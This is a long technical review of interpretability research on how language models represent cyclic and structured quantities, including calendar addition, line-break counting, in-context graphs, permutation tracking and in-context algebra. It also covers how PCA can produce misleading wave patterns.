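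| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

Removing these 28 neurons hurts addition most, but it also roughly halves accuracy on the calendar questions. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts must contribute. When only these neurons remain, most of the resulting mistakes involve sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed neurons with long periods.

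The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group calculates the sum's position on its own circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the outputs of the period-5 group should add up to an arrow at 144° and those of the period-10 group to an arrow at 72°. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In 17 of the 28, when the question is about hours, one factor depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of steps, and the clock algorithm also needs such products. In one neuron, for example, one factor is high when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other is high when the number of steps is one more than a multiple of five.

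Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed only these two, the model's predictions shifted towards the months on either side of the right answer, as expected if the period-2 circle separates neighbouring numbers.

So symmetry was a good guide to the kind of feature, but the group based on the calendar was wrong. The circles have the periods of decimal notation. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, as in addition on a clock with ten hours. *The Discrete-Log Clock* also had to find the right group, but the task determined that group, while here the group depends on a method the model learned for other tasks.

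Weekdays fit this account less well. When the researchers patched weekday questions into addition prompts, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. When they steered with the Fourier features, treating Saturday as 0 worked best. They suggest that the offset of four arises because weekdays have no standard numbering, but they have no good explanation for why Saturday works best as 0. The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday to the following Friday are 10 to 16. The Fourier features they used to steer weekdays have periods 2, 5 and 10, so they are the same for these numbers as for 0 to 6. This wouldn't explain why the model starts at 5.

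### Combining the two sets of interventions

The findings of Engels and colleagues are compatible with those of Feucht and colleagues because they concern different stages. In the early layers, at the word "August", the model uses the angle on the circle to identify the month. By layer 18, the last position holds a number that the model can add. A circle for the answer appears several layers later. Engels and colleagues placed the calculation of the answer in the neurons around layers 20 to 25. That calculation could be the step that turns 14 into February, although they studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, not Llama-3.1-8B.

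Feucht and colleagues don't trace how the model turns the circle at "August" into an 8, and they say they didn't study how it turns the sum into a month. One could test the first conversion by combining the two experiments, moving the activation at "August" to October's point on the circle and then patching the layer-18 result into an addition prompt. If the model gets the number from the circle, it should answer 16 instead of 14.

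The evidence for addition comes from one model and three cyclic concepts, with questions that only count forwards. The researchers didn't test "what month is four months before July?" or ask how many months separate two dates. A model might use a different method for those, and another model might use rotation even for the forward questions. The 28 neurons also mattered for differently worded questions, but the model did badly on some of these to begin with. For example, it correctly answered only 19% of questions about when a pregnant woman would give birth.

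### Counting characters in a line

Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, a language model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width, and the length of the next word. It has to infer all three because its input consists of tokens, not characters.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the original line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks well at every width. In their main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model has to start a new line.

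At layer 2, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. A linear probe could predict the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't mean that the model represents the count along a straight line, because linear probes could also recover dates from curved representations of years.

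The model builds this curve by adding the outputs of several attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Heads in the first layer roughly estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct it for longer or shorter tokens. Each of these heads contributes an almost straight line, and together they make a curve. Five of them predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

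### Shifting one curve along another

At each line break, the model also represents the length of the line that just ended, on a separate curve. It estimates the space left by comparing this curve with the one for the current character count. The comparison has a symmetry, because the space left stays the same when the count and the line length grow by the same amount. For example, 42 characters out of 50 and 72 out of 80 both leave 8.

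An attention head scores each earlier position by the dot product of a vector for the current position and a vector for the earlier one, and draws information mostly from positions with high scores. If the model represented the count and the width each as a single number, the score could only be a multiple of their product, plus terms that grow steadily with either number, so it would not peak where the two are close.

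On a circle, this is easy. In a simplified version, a count of i sits at the angle 2° · i and a width of k at 2° · k. If a head rotates the count forward by 16°, or eight characters, before taking the dot product, the score is

cos(2° · (k − i − 8))

This is highest when exactly eight characters are left, whatever the width, but with 20 left it is still cos 24°, or 0.91. As with modular addition, a single slow circle distinguishes nearby values poorly, and adding faster ones helps.

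Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something close to this with the real curves. In the original activations, the curves for count and width are not aligned. The head's weights line up each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer doesn't align them.

One such head is not enough. For example, one head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset. The sum of their outputs forms a new curve for the number of characters left. This curve lies mostly in two dimensions and spaces the values evenly.

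Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate activations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary computed from averaged activations gave an AUC of 0.91 on real text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The errors come partly from the three-dimensional simplification and partly from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

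### Testing the curves

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that contain the character count, the model's error clearly rose if the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. They then replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, in three early layers and at the last two positions of the prompt. This changed whether the model predicted a line break or "aluminum", even when they changed only the six directions of the curve. Doing the same with the curve for characters left gave similar results.

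As with the circle of days, these replacements show that the model uses the quantity, but they don't identify the algorithm, because many algorithms would respond to them in the same way. The evidence for shifting comes from the heads' weights and from when each head attends to the line break. Feucht and colleagues had to infer their algorithm mostly from patching and neuron activations, but here the alignment is visible in the matrices that compare the two curves.

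The researchers also used their account to make the model err. They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt, the heads attended less to the previous line break, and the model no longer correctly predicted a new line. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly delimiters or symbols from code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to change the prediction more, as expected if the heads do the counting.

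The researchers didn't establish the full mechanism, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width and how it handles words made of several tokens. It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that an open model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Where the ripples come from

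The curve for character counts is rippled. As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity between their representations falls, becomes negative, and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and explain it as a compromise between telling counts apart and using few dimensions.

To keep 150 counts distinct, a model would ideally make each one similar to its close neighbours and unrelated to the rest. This takes about 150 dimensions. To see what happens with fewer, suppose the counts lie around a circle, so that similarity depends only on distance. The best approximation keeps the largest eigenvectors of the table of similarities, which are Fourier modes, as they were for the months. With five dimensions, these are the constant, one slow wave and one wave that is twice as fast, each wave with a sine and a cosine. For a very narrow peak they have nearly equal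 weight, so the similarity at an angle x is

(1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x) / 5

| Angle between two points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

The missing faster waves would have cancelled the negative values and the small second peak. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its near neighbours and repelling the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, so ripples can arise without anyone choosing Fourier modes.

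On a curve made of Fourier modes, a single rotation moves every point to the next one, so an attention head can shift the whole curve along itself with one matrix. Gurnee and colleagues point out that rippled curves like those in their simulation generally don't allow this. A head has to apply the same matrix to every count, so the shift symmetry helps explain how one head can work for every line width.

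The symmetry is only approximate, because character counts, unlike positions on a circle, have a beginning and an end. The model also represents high counts less precisely, so the SAE-like features that cover the curve respond to wider ranges of counts further along the line. Even so, Fourier modes explained at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible set of the same number of directions.

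Karkada and colleagues used nearly the same mathematics to explain the bent ring of months, but their eigenvalues come from how often words appear in text. Gurnee and colleagues instead assume which counts a model should keep apart and show that a rippled curve keeps them apart efficiently. Their argument makes the ripples less surprising, but it doesn't prove that training produced them for this reason.

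### How the researchers found the mechanism

Symmetry explained the line-breaking mechanism only after it had been found. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with probing and patching. They hadn't realised that they needed to separate the character count from the line width, they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and their first probes looked for a single direction.

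The researchers made progress by studying features like those from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). While tracing which features contributed to a predicted line break, they found one that responded when the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long, and another that responded when the current line's character count was 35 to 50. Several such features were often active at once, with different strengths, so they suspected that the features were tracing a continuous curve. The analysis in terms of rotations and Fourier modes is in an appendix. They did make one successful prediction. After finding one attention head that shifts the curves, they expected to find others, because a single head couldn't produce enough curvature in the output.

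The space left on a line depends only on the difference between the line width and the character count. The researchers could have started from this symmetry and looked for curves whose points a fixed matrix shifts along the curve. That would have ruled out their first guess, a single direction. They couldn't have predicted from the symmetry that the model stores the width only at line breaks, or that it compares the curves in attention and not in its neurons.

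### Why a model might bypass a suitable circle

Both models have a geometry that suits their task, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use it for the main calculation. The calendar circle would have been enough to answer the month questions, and Llama-3.1-8B already multiplies its decimal coordinates on a circle. The difficulty of rotation for a transformer therefore probably doesn't explain the difference.

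A more likely reason is the training data. Text with fixed line widths is common, so a model that predicts line breaks well makes fewer errors on a lot of text. Questions such as which month comes five months after March are presumably much rarer, and a model that can already add decimal numbers can answer them by converting months to numbers and back. Seasonal patterns in text can produce the circle of months without any of these questions, so the circle is no reason to expect an algorithm that uses it. But neither group studied the other's task, so a difference between the two models could also explain the contrast.

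The model's behaviour gave reason to doubt the rotation hypothesis before anyone looked inside the model. The model was less accurate when an answer passed December, so its behaviour lacked the symmetry that rotation would produce. Perfectly symmetric answers wouldn't have proved rotation, though, because a model that added and converted without mistakes would give the same answers.

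## Rings, permutations and unnamed algebra supplied in a prompt

Researchers can only estimate how symmetric ordinary text is, so in three sets of experiments they invented data whose symmetry they knew exactly. The model had to work out from its input sequence how words were connected, where objects ended up after many rearrangements, or what arbitrary letters stood for.

### Words on a ring or a grid

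Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed ordinary words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long prompt that followed the links. For a 4-by-4 grid, the prompt was a random walk in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. For a ring, it was a series of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours. The model got no training beyond its usual training on text, so it could learn the links only from the prompt.

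At different points in the prompt, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the prompt grew, the plotted points came to form the grid or ring. With the ring, for example, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring described by the prompt. Four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

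To predict the shape, Park and colleagues used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and the sum runs over linked pairs. The energy is low when linked words have similar activations. It would be zero if all the words had the same activation, so the theorem requires the activations to spread out in several directions, by a different minimum amount in each. The principal components of the lowest-energy arrangement are then the lowest-energy patterns of the graph, apart from the constant one.

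On a ring, these patterns are Fourier modes. The slowest mode has the lowest energy because it changes least from one word to the next, so the first two components give a circle. Energy determines the order of the modes here, whereas co-occurrence in text determined it for the months.

Symmetry explains much less about the grid, because its only symmetries are the eight rotations and reflections of a square, and none of these moves a corner to the middle. The prediction comes instead from the links, which place the four columns at 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, and the rows likewise, so the middle gap is wider than the outer ones. Park and colleagues noticed this widening in the model's grid and attributed it to the walk visiting central words more often, but their own prediction already implies some of it.

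The first two components had cosine similarities with the predicted patterns of 0.93 to 0.95 for the ring and the grid, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal graph. For the ring, the researchers used a layer where they had already seen a ring.

They also placed the days of the week on a new ring in shuffled order. The first two components still showed the usual week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. Even so, as the prompt grew, the model switched from predicting the usual neighbours to predicting the new ones. The third and fourth components might have shown the new ring without the prompt, because the week's circle can have faster Fourier modes, and one of these already looks like the new ring if the new order jumps by the same number of days at every step. But the energy in those components fell as the prompt grew, so the prompt probably contributed.

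### Whether the model uses the layout

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to neighbours of the current word. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and they concluded that the new arrangement allows the model to do the task.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit predicts that the current word will be followed by whatever followed it earlier. If "bird" came after "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, this prediction is always a valid neighbour, because each step moves to a neighbour. In the circuit, previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it, and induction heads use this to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word.

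This reply tested Llama-3.1-8B on the grid with some of its 1,024 heads switched off. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.60 without the top four induction heads, and to 0.40 without the top 32. It fell to 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads, but only to 0.85 without 32 random heads. The grid layout survived the loss of the induction heads, which shows that having the layout is not enough to do the task well. The layout broke up without the previous-token heads.

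These heads could produce the grid as a side effect. Each word's activation picks up some information about the previous word, which is always a neighbour. A word's average activation over many occurrences therefore contains a mixture of its neighbours' activations. To test this, the researchers gave the 16 words random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round was enough to produce a clear grid.

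A ring shows why averaging gives the same picture as minimising energy. If a pattern advances by an angle θ from one word to the next, its energy is proportional to 2 − 2 cos θ, and adding the neighbours' average multiplies the pattern by 1 + cos θ. The table shows both for a ring of ten words.

| Times the pattern goes around the ring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.38 | 1.38 | 2.62 | 3.62 | 4 |
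| Factor from averaging neighbours | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |

Both explanations put the modes in the same order, so the close match with the predicted patterns can't tell us which is right.

Park and colleagues had themselves tested a form of copying. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model predicted perfectly after the current word had appeared once or twice. The real curves for the ring and grid instead rose slowly and then faster. This rules out perfect copying, but not a circuit that copies more reliably as examples accumulate.

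They also moved the last word's activation to another word's position along the first few principal components. With three components, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new word 77% of the time on the ring and 68% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. An induction circuit could produce the same result, because the change makes the current word look like a different word, and the circuit would then predict what followed that word earlier in the prompt.

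The averaging explanation is also incomplete. Real heads transform what they copy instead of simply adding it. They are also active from the start of the prompt, while the grid becomes clear only much later. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) mixes walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt, and argues that the model both infers the structure and uses induction circuits, in parallel.

A task that copying can't solve is a better test of whether the model uses the layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that activations come to match the graph, but reports that models have trouble using these representations, for instance when an instruction separates the walk from the question. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asks for a word two links away, leaving out pairs that appear two positions apart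 in the walk, and reports that worked examples get models to use the structure. The model may therefore have the layout available but not normally use it to predict the next word.

### Tracking rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the order of the objects after each one. Each rearrangement had its own fixed symbol. In most experiments, they further trained Pythia-160M, a small open model already trained on text. They also used other Pythia and GPT-2 models, some already trained on text and others starting from random weights.

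Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. A model can find whether the final result is even or odd just by counting the odd rearrangements, and their order doesn't matter. This shortcut works because parity is the sign irrep, whose values are single numbers, and numbers give the same product in any order. For three or more objects, the sign irrep is the only non-trivial irrep made of single numbers. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible results, which leaves 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.

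Li and colleagues considered four algorithms:

- The sequential algorithm applies one rearrangement per layer, so 100 of them would take about 100 layers.
- The parallel algorithm finds the result in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four, and so on. It can do this because (ab)(cd) equals ((ab)c)d in any group. Seven rounds are enough for 100 rearrangements.
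- The parity-associative algorithm finds the parity in the early layers and the rest of the answer by the associative method.

To distinguish the sequential algorithm from the associative one, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for the first part of the sequence. This brings back the original answer only if the restored part contains the information the last position needs about the first rearrangement. That information moves one position per layer in the sequential algorithm, but in the associative algorithm the distance doubles with each layer, so the restored part has to be about twice as long at each successive layer.

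Every model they analysed this way showed the doubling pattern, and they found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm. But in some models, restoring activations after the early layers gave an answer with the wrong parity, because the last position had already received the parity of the changed sequence. Several other tests separated the same two kinds of model. The parity-head score in the table is the percentage of sequence lengths at which an attention head gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones.

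| Test | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Works at the last layer or not at all | Works from the early layers |
| Highest parity-head score, three objects | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Highest parity-head score, five objects | 5.9% | 83.6% |
| Order of learning | Parity and full answer together | Parity first |
| On ever longer sequences | Parity and full answer fail together | Full answer fails first |

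Li and colleagues caution that a model could pass these tests without following the algorithm exactly. The division into two kinds is still convincing, because such different tests all support it.

For three objects, group theory also provides a complete shortcut, but the models apparently didn't learn it. The six rearrangements are the symmetries of a triangle, so a model could count the reflections to get the parity and then count the rotations modulo 3, adding or subtracting each rotation depending on the reflections before it. More generally, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a network can compute a nested product of simpler algebras with one block of layers for each algebra. The rearrangements of five objects can't be reduced to a series of such counts. Symmetry can therefore be used to correctly identify parity as a possible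 shortcut, but it couldn't be used to predict which models would use parity or that they apparently wouldn't learn the faster method for three objects.

Pythia models already trained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those starting from random weights tended to learn the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had earlier training. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned, but model size made little difference. The researchers could also steer the choice by training models on a different task first. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use it. Models with random starting weights always learned the associative algorithm if they first trained on made-up documents in which certain rearrangements tended to appear together. Models that learned the associative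 algorithm generally did better on longer sequences.

In the parity-associative models for three objects, the activations for the six possible results formed a triangular prism. The height gave the parity, and each of the three upright edges joined an even result to an odd one. The height corresponds to the sign irrep and the triangle to the two-dimensional irrep, so these features are among those predicted from the group. Li and colleagues suggest that the pairing of results may show which basic moves a model uses to build the others. But this is weak evidence, because all six ways of pairing even results with odd ones correspond to applying a swap before or after the other moves. In the five-object model they examined, activations clustered by where the first object ended up, which is the kind of feature that Stander and colleagues found in their coset circuits.

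### Letters whose meaning changes

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch, only on lists of products such as "kb=i". The letters stood for members of small groups, either rotations of a clock with 3 to 10 hours or rotations and reflections of a polygon with 3 to 5 sides. The meanings of the 16 letters changed from list to list, and a list often drew on several groups, so "k" could be a rotation in one list and a reflection in the next.

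With enough products in the list, the network almost always answered correctly, even when the list included neither the product in question nor its reverse. It also did well on eight-member groups that were not used in training.

Todd and colleagues identified several procedures. The simplest is to copy the answer if the same product has appeared before, or if the reversed one has. Together these could solve about 80% of the training problems. One attention head did most of the copying. Patching its activations from a list with a repeated product into a list without one raised the probability of the answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head also copied the answers of reversed products when order mattered, and in polygon groups its preferred letter was then right only 32.5% of the time.

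If one of the two letters is the identity, which leaves every other member unchanged, the answer is the other letter. One head raised the scores of both letters, and the copying head lowered the score of the identity. The researchers triggered this behaviour artificially by pushing the activations in the direction that marks identity problems and adding a false product in which the left-hand letter acted as the identity. The network then answered with the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

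The third procedure is elimination, much as in a sudoku. Suppose a list contains kd=k, kk=b, bb=d and ik=d, and the question is kb. The letters k, b, d and i belong to the same group. Multiplying k by different letters must give different answers, so kd=k and kk=b rule out k and b. For the same reason, bb=d rules out d, because it also has b on the right. Only i remains. (On a clock with four hours, d, k, b and i could be 0, 1, 2 and 3.)

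To test this, Todd and colleagues looked for one set of directions that encodes the letters in the group and another that encodes those already ruled out. When they swapped the first set between lists, they correctly predicted the network's new answer 99.8% of the time.

They also wrote a program for each procedure and applied the programs in turn to problems that copying can't solve. For each program, the table gives the additional share of problems it solved, averaged over lists of different lengths, and the network's accuracy on separate problems designed for that procedure, with 50 products in the list. Associativity here means combining known products, for example using xg=f and gh=y to find xy from fh.

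| Procedure | Problems solved by the program | Network's accuracy on designed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 28.7% | 99.0% |
| Elimination | 39.1% | 97.0% |
| Associativity | 16.9% | 60.2% |

The three programs solved 84.7% of the problems in total, and the network solved 87.3%. The three procedures explain less of the network's accuracy than these similar totals suggest. If the network's accuracy on each kind of problem matched the last column, the procedures would give it only about 77%, so it probably has other ways to find or guess an answer.

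Todd and colleagues conclude that the network uses symbolic procedures instead of the Fourier features found earlier with fixed symbols. They base this on the procedures they identified and don't report searching for Fourier modes or irreps, so the network could contain some that they missed. But its weak result on associativity problems also counts against irreps. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a network that had assigned the right matrices to the letters should have little trouble with those problems. Elimination doesn't need a group, and it worked just as well on multiplication tables in which each letter appears once in every row and column but associativity can fail.

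### Why fixed symbols favour circles

In the networks trained on modular addition, the symbol for 8 always meant 8, so the network could store its position on a circle in the embedding and reuse it in every sum. Todd and colleagues cite work by Zhong and Andreas in which transformers learned the familiar geometric solutions even when only their embeddings were trained and all other weights stayed random. Much of the solution can therefore lie in the embedding.

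When letters change their meaning, they have no fixed position for the embedding to store. Over the whole of training, the 16 letters are interchangeable, so the data are symmetric under every rearrangement of them. This symmetry suggests that the letters will be equally far apart rather than arranged in a ring, as with seasons that all appear together equally often. The group that matters for the embedding is therefore the one that rearranges the letters, not the groups whose products the network computes.

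Some of the network's features fit this prediction. For each letter, Todd and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether it belonged to the current group, and the probes for different letters pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Training treated the letters symmetrically, except that "a" never stood for the identity. Among the probes for letters already ruled out, the one for "a" had the lowest accuracy, at 77% compared with 81% to 87% for the others.

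The network could instead build a new circle for each list, but the products don't fully determine where the letters go. On a clock with four hours, swapping 1 and 3 leaves every sum true, so "k" could go at either 1 or 3. The network would have to pick a position for "k", place the other letters to match and then add the angles. Copying and elimination get an answer directly from the list.

Changing symbols may not be the whole reason, because Todd and colleagues' network was also given up to 199 solved products, while the networks trained on modular addition were given none. Training the same network on the same lists with fixed letters would separate the two explanations. The models that tracked rearrangements don't separate them, because they had fixed symbols and no solved products, so the geometric features that Li and colleagues found would be expected under either explanation.

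## Testing a symmetry that is approximate or unknown

For ordinary text and photographs, researchers have to argue both that the data has a symmetry and that the symmetry affects what the network learns. Often their main evidence is a plot in which the activations trace a circle or a wave, but data without any such symmetry can produce similar plots.

### Why smooth data produce waves

Most of these plots show principal components, which principal component analysis (PCA) ranks by how much the data vary along them. Suppose the data lie along a line, as years do, and nearby points are similar while distant ones are not. The first component changes gradually from one end of the line to the other. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first, and the smoothest such pattern is a hump. Each further component changes direction once more than the last, so the components look like sine waves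 of increasing frequency. Plotting one against another gives a Lissajous curve, whatever the data represent.

Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed how easily this can mislead. They simulated populations that exchanged migrants equally in all directions on a square grid, and mapped the principal components of the resulting genetic data. The first was a gradient across the grid, the second was a gradient at right angles to it, and the next two were usually a saddle and a mound. Four of the ten simulations produced a gradient from north-west to south-east that could be mistaken for the trace of an ancient migration, although their migration histories were independent and had no preferred direction.

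Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In 2023 Shinn described it in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that paper, explain that wave-like components arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when they are shifted copies of one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted copies. If every neuron responds with the same bump z(t), but neuron i responds earlier by a small time τᵢ, its response is roughly

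z(t) + τᵢ z′(t)

When neurons' responses are shifted copies of one bump in time, PCA finds a second component shaped like the bump's slope, positive and then negative, although no neuron oscillates. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are also copies of one bump, shifted in orientation instead of time.

Sine waves in PCA don't prove that the statistics stay the same under shifts. A random walk also produces sine waves, which form Lissajous curves when plotted against each other, but it lacks the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume. The covariance between its positions after s and t steps is proportional to the smaller of s and t, so it is far higher for steps 101 and 102 than for steps 1 and 2. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which uses PCA to follow small networks through training, warns that turning points in such plots may not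 mean anything. The researchers trusted theirs only because a separate measure of the networks' errors showed the same trend.

The Lissajous curves for the years are particularly limited evidence of a symmetry. They show that nearby years have similar embeddings, but that similarity alone would produce curves of roughly the same shape.

### Predictions that smoothness doesn't make

One useful test is whether the curve closes. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan Plateau, but the two populations that meet in Siberia don't interbreed, so the ring is genetically open. When Novembre and Stephens applied PCA to genetic markers from these birds, the first two components formed a horseshoe, so a ring on the map doesn't guarantee a closed curve in PCA. For months of the year, the corresponding test is whether December is as close to January as other neighbouring months are to each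 other.

A ring also differs from a line in its eigenvalues. Each wave on a ring comes as a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue, because a shift turns either one into a mixture of the two. The table compares the line used earlier for years with a ring of the same length. Both use an exponential kernel, exp(−distance), and the ring's kernel adds the contributions from both directions around the ring.

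| Component | Eigenvalue on a line | Eigenvalue on a ring |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Storan and colleagues found that the first four eigenvalues for the months form two approximate pairs, and that both members of each pair have the same frequency. They are sensibly cautious in calling this a hint of cyclic symmetry, because other symmetries also produce pairs. For example, the two gradients on a square grid have equal eigenvalues because a quarter turn takes one to the other.

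The sizes of the circles provide a stricter test if the kernel comes from a separate measurement. With an exponential kernel exp(−distance/σ) and many evenly spaced words, the circle that goes around twice a year should have 52% of the radius of the main circle if σ is 1, and 74% if σ is 0.2. Smoothness alone predicts only that the second circle should be smaller. For this test, researchers would measure σ in text and the radii in a language model's activations. Storan and colleagues' test on ChordBERT isn't independent in this way, since they estimated the kernel from the same activations whose arrangement they were predicting.

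The order of the frequencies can also rule out smoothness as the explanation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, notes that in phantom oscillations, lower frequencies explain more variance. The first two components of its embeddings for the number of protons instead separate even numbers from odd ones, the fastest possible alternation. The networks trained to add modulo 113 also relied on frequencies such as 14 and 35 rather than 1 and 2.

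Predictions are harder to imitate when they come from groups in which the order of operations matters. In Storan and colleagues' theorem, a d-dimensional irrep produces sets of d equal eigenvalues, so four-dimensional irreps should give sets of four. On the sphere, the sets have three, five and seven members. Smooth variation along a line gives no reason to expect sets of these sizes. For chords, comparing rival groups adds a further check, because transposition and inversion fitted the chorales much better than a version of the same abstract group that moves the chords differently.

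Shuffling the labels, the control that Storan and colleagues use most, is less informative here. Putting the months in random order destroys both smoothness and symmetry, so a better fit with the real order is not evidence for one over the other. A better control would keep the smoothness and break the symmetry. For example, one could compute embeddings from an artificial table in which co-occurrence declines with distance along a line from January to December, then measure how well they match the predicted circles.

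### How much asymmetry a circle survives

No real table is exactly symmetric, so it helps to know how much a given error distorts the circle. For example, in the table for the four seasons, we can raise the entry for winter and spring from 0.2 to 0.4 and leave the other neighbouring pairs at 0.2.

To first order, this changes the eigenvalue of a pattern of length 1 by 2 × 0.2 × (its value at winter) × (its value at spring). The circle's two patterns both had the eigenvalue 1.4, so any two perpendicular patterns in the same plane would have described it equally well. The disturbance singles out two of them, which for winter, spring, summer and autumn have the values

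½ (1, 1, −1, −1) and ½ (1, −1, −1, 1)

The first eigenvalue rises by 0.4 × ¼ = 0.1 to 1.5, and the second falls by 0.1 to 1.3. The arrangement's width in each direction is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the circle becomes an ellipse whose short axis is √(1.3/1.5) ≈ 0.93 times its long axis, which is still recognisably a ring. The four seasons, which formed a square with sides of 1.18, now form a rectangle measuring 1.22 by 1.14, with winter and spring on the same short side.

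The circle survives because the next eigenvalue, which belongs to the alternating pattern, is only 0.2, or 1.2 below the circle's. The disturbance couples the two patterns with strength 0.1, so it mixes the alternating pattern into the circle by roughly 0.1/1.2, or 0.08. This tilts the plane of the circle by about 5°.

If all four seasons had started equally associated, with 0.2 between every pair, the three patterns would all have the eigenvalue 0.8, with no gap between them. Raising the entry for winter and spring to 0.4 changes the eigenvalues to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the difference between winter and spring lies entirely in the pattern with 0.6. A two-dimensional plot leaves this pattern out, so it draws winter and spring at the same point, although their actual distance has only fallen from 1.26 to 1.10.

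The usual measure of approximate symmetry, R², doesn't detect this difference. If we average each disturbed table over the rotations of the ring, the averages explain 98% of the variance in the first table and 97% in the second. A high R² is reassuring only if the remaining error is small compared with the gap. The many seasonal words widen the gap, which helps explain why the circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted the month table.

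When two eigenvalues are equal, even a tiny disturbance determines which direction in their plane comes first. This is why the leading gradient in Novembre and Stephens' simulations pointed in different directions in different runs, while the second was always perpendicular to it. Researchers should therefore compare the plane spanned by each pair between models, not the individual components.

### Periodic spectra without usable features

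Language models represent numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10. This pattern can't come from smoothness, because it makes 9 more similar to 19 than to 10 in some respects. But it could also come from something as uninteresting as how often each number appears in text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3. They found peaks at these periods in transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The frequencies of the numbers in text also had peaks at these periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

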